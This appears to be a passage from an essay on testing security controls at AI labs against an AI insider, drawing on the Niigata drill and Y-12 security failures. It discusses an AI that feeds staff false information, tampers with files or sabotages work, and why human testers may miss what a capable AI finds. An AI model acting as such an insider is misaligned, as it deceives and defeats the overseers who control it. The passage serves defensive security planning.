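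A day without AI tests whether people can still do the essential work themselves. Staff switch off the AI systems and try to stop a training run, read raw test results and find the record of an approval. They will probably discover a dependence nobody had written down, such as a phone list that only the AI assistant can find. But people can prepare for a planned day, and it doesn't show whether they would notice that they needed to switch the AI off.

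The choice of scenario matters too. Bunn and Sagan describe how Japan's Niigata Prefecture planned a drill in 2010 for an earthquake combined with a nuclear accident, three years after an earthquake had shut down a nuclear plant there. The nuclear regulator advised that this would cause unnecessary anxiety, so the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead. A lab that practises only for its AI being unavailable similarly avoids the harder case, in which the AI is still running and sending staff false information.

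### When the AI is more capable than the testers

Apart from cable tracing, all these tests depend on people imitating an attacker, and people are imperfect stand-ins for a capable AI. Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by humans. That is a fair description of the harms, since both can leak, steal and sabotage, but a human tester can't read every message a manager has sent and then write a hundred versions of a request to suit that manager. A more capable AI might also find a kind of attack that no tester has imagined.

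A failed test is therefore much more informative than a passed one. If an amateur gets past a control, a capable AI probably can too. If a skilled human team can't get past it, the lab has learned only that the control stops people of about that skill. Using a capable model as the tester narrows the skill gap between tester and insider, but the model may hold back, and a later model may be more capable. The lab should repeat the tests for each new model and record each miss rate together with who or what did the testing.

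Cable tracing is less affected by this problem, because people can see that a cable is missing however clever the AI is. This is a practical argument for controls that people can verify by looking.

### Whether an untested control is worse than none

Some people would argue that a lab is better off with no control than with an untested one, because nobody would rely on a control that doesn't exist. What happened at Y-12 partly supports this view. The inspector general called confidence in the site's security "unjustified" and thought it might have led to complacency. Officials also cited new technology as a reason for cuts before anyone knew how the guards would respond to it.

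Imperfect barriers can still be worthwhile because they make an attack harder and more likely to be exposed. If an AI insider has to tamper with three separate files and a check catches each change 60% of the time, it has only about a 6% chance of getting all three through, provided the results are independent. Exposure is also worse for an AI insider than for a human one in one respect, because catching one copy gives the lab a reason to suspend every copy of that model. ECRI similarly concludes that independent double checks are worth the effort when hospitals use them selectively and do them properly.

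The argument for imperfect barriers is stronger, because a weak control does harm mainly when people give up other safeguards in exchange for it. A lab can install a lock before testing it, as long as it makes every decision about access as if the door were unlocked. This is hard, because people who see a locked door every day will come to rely on it. When the lab installs a control, it should therefore write down which other safeguards must stay and what test result would justify removing them.

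Expensive controls still need that test. Y-12 spent more than $50 million upgrading its physical security. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the government watchdog group POGO, reports that the project's own managers and a team of consultants found the new systems so poor that they needed extensive re-engineering.
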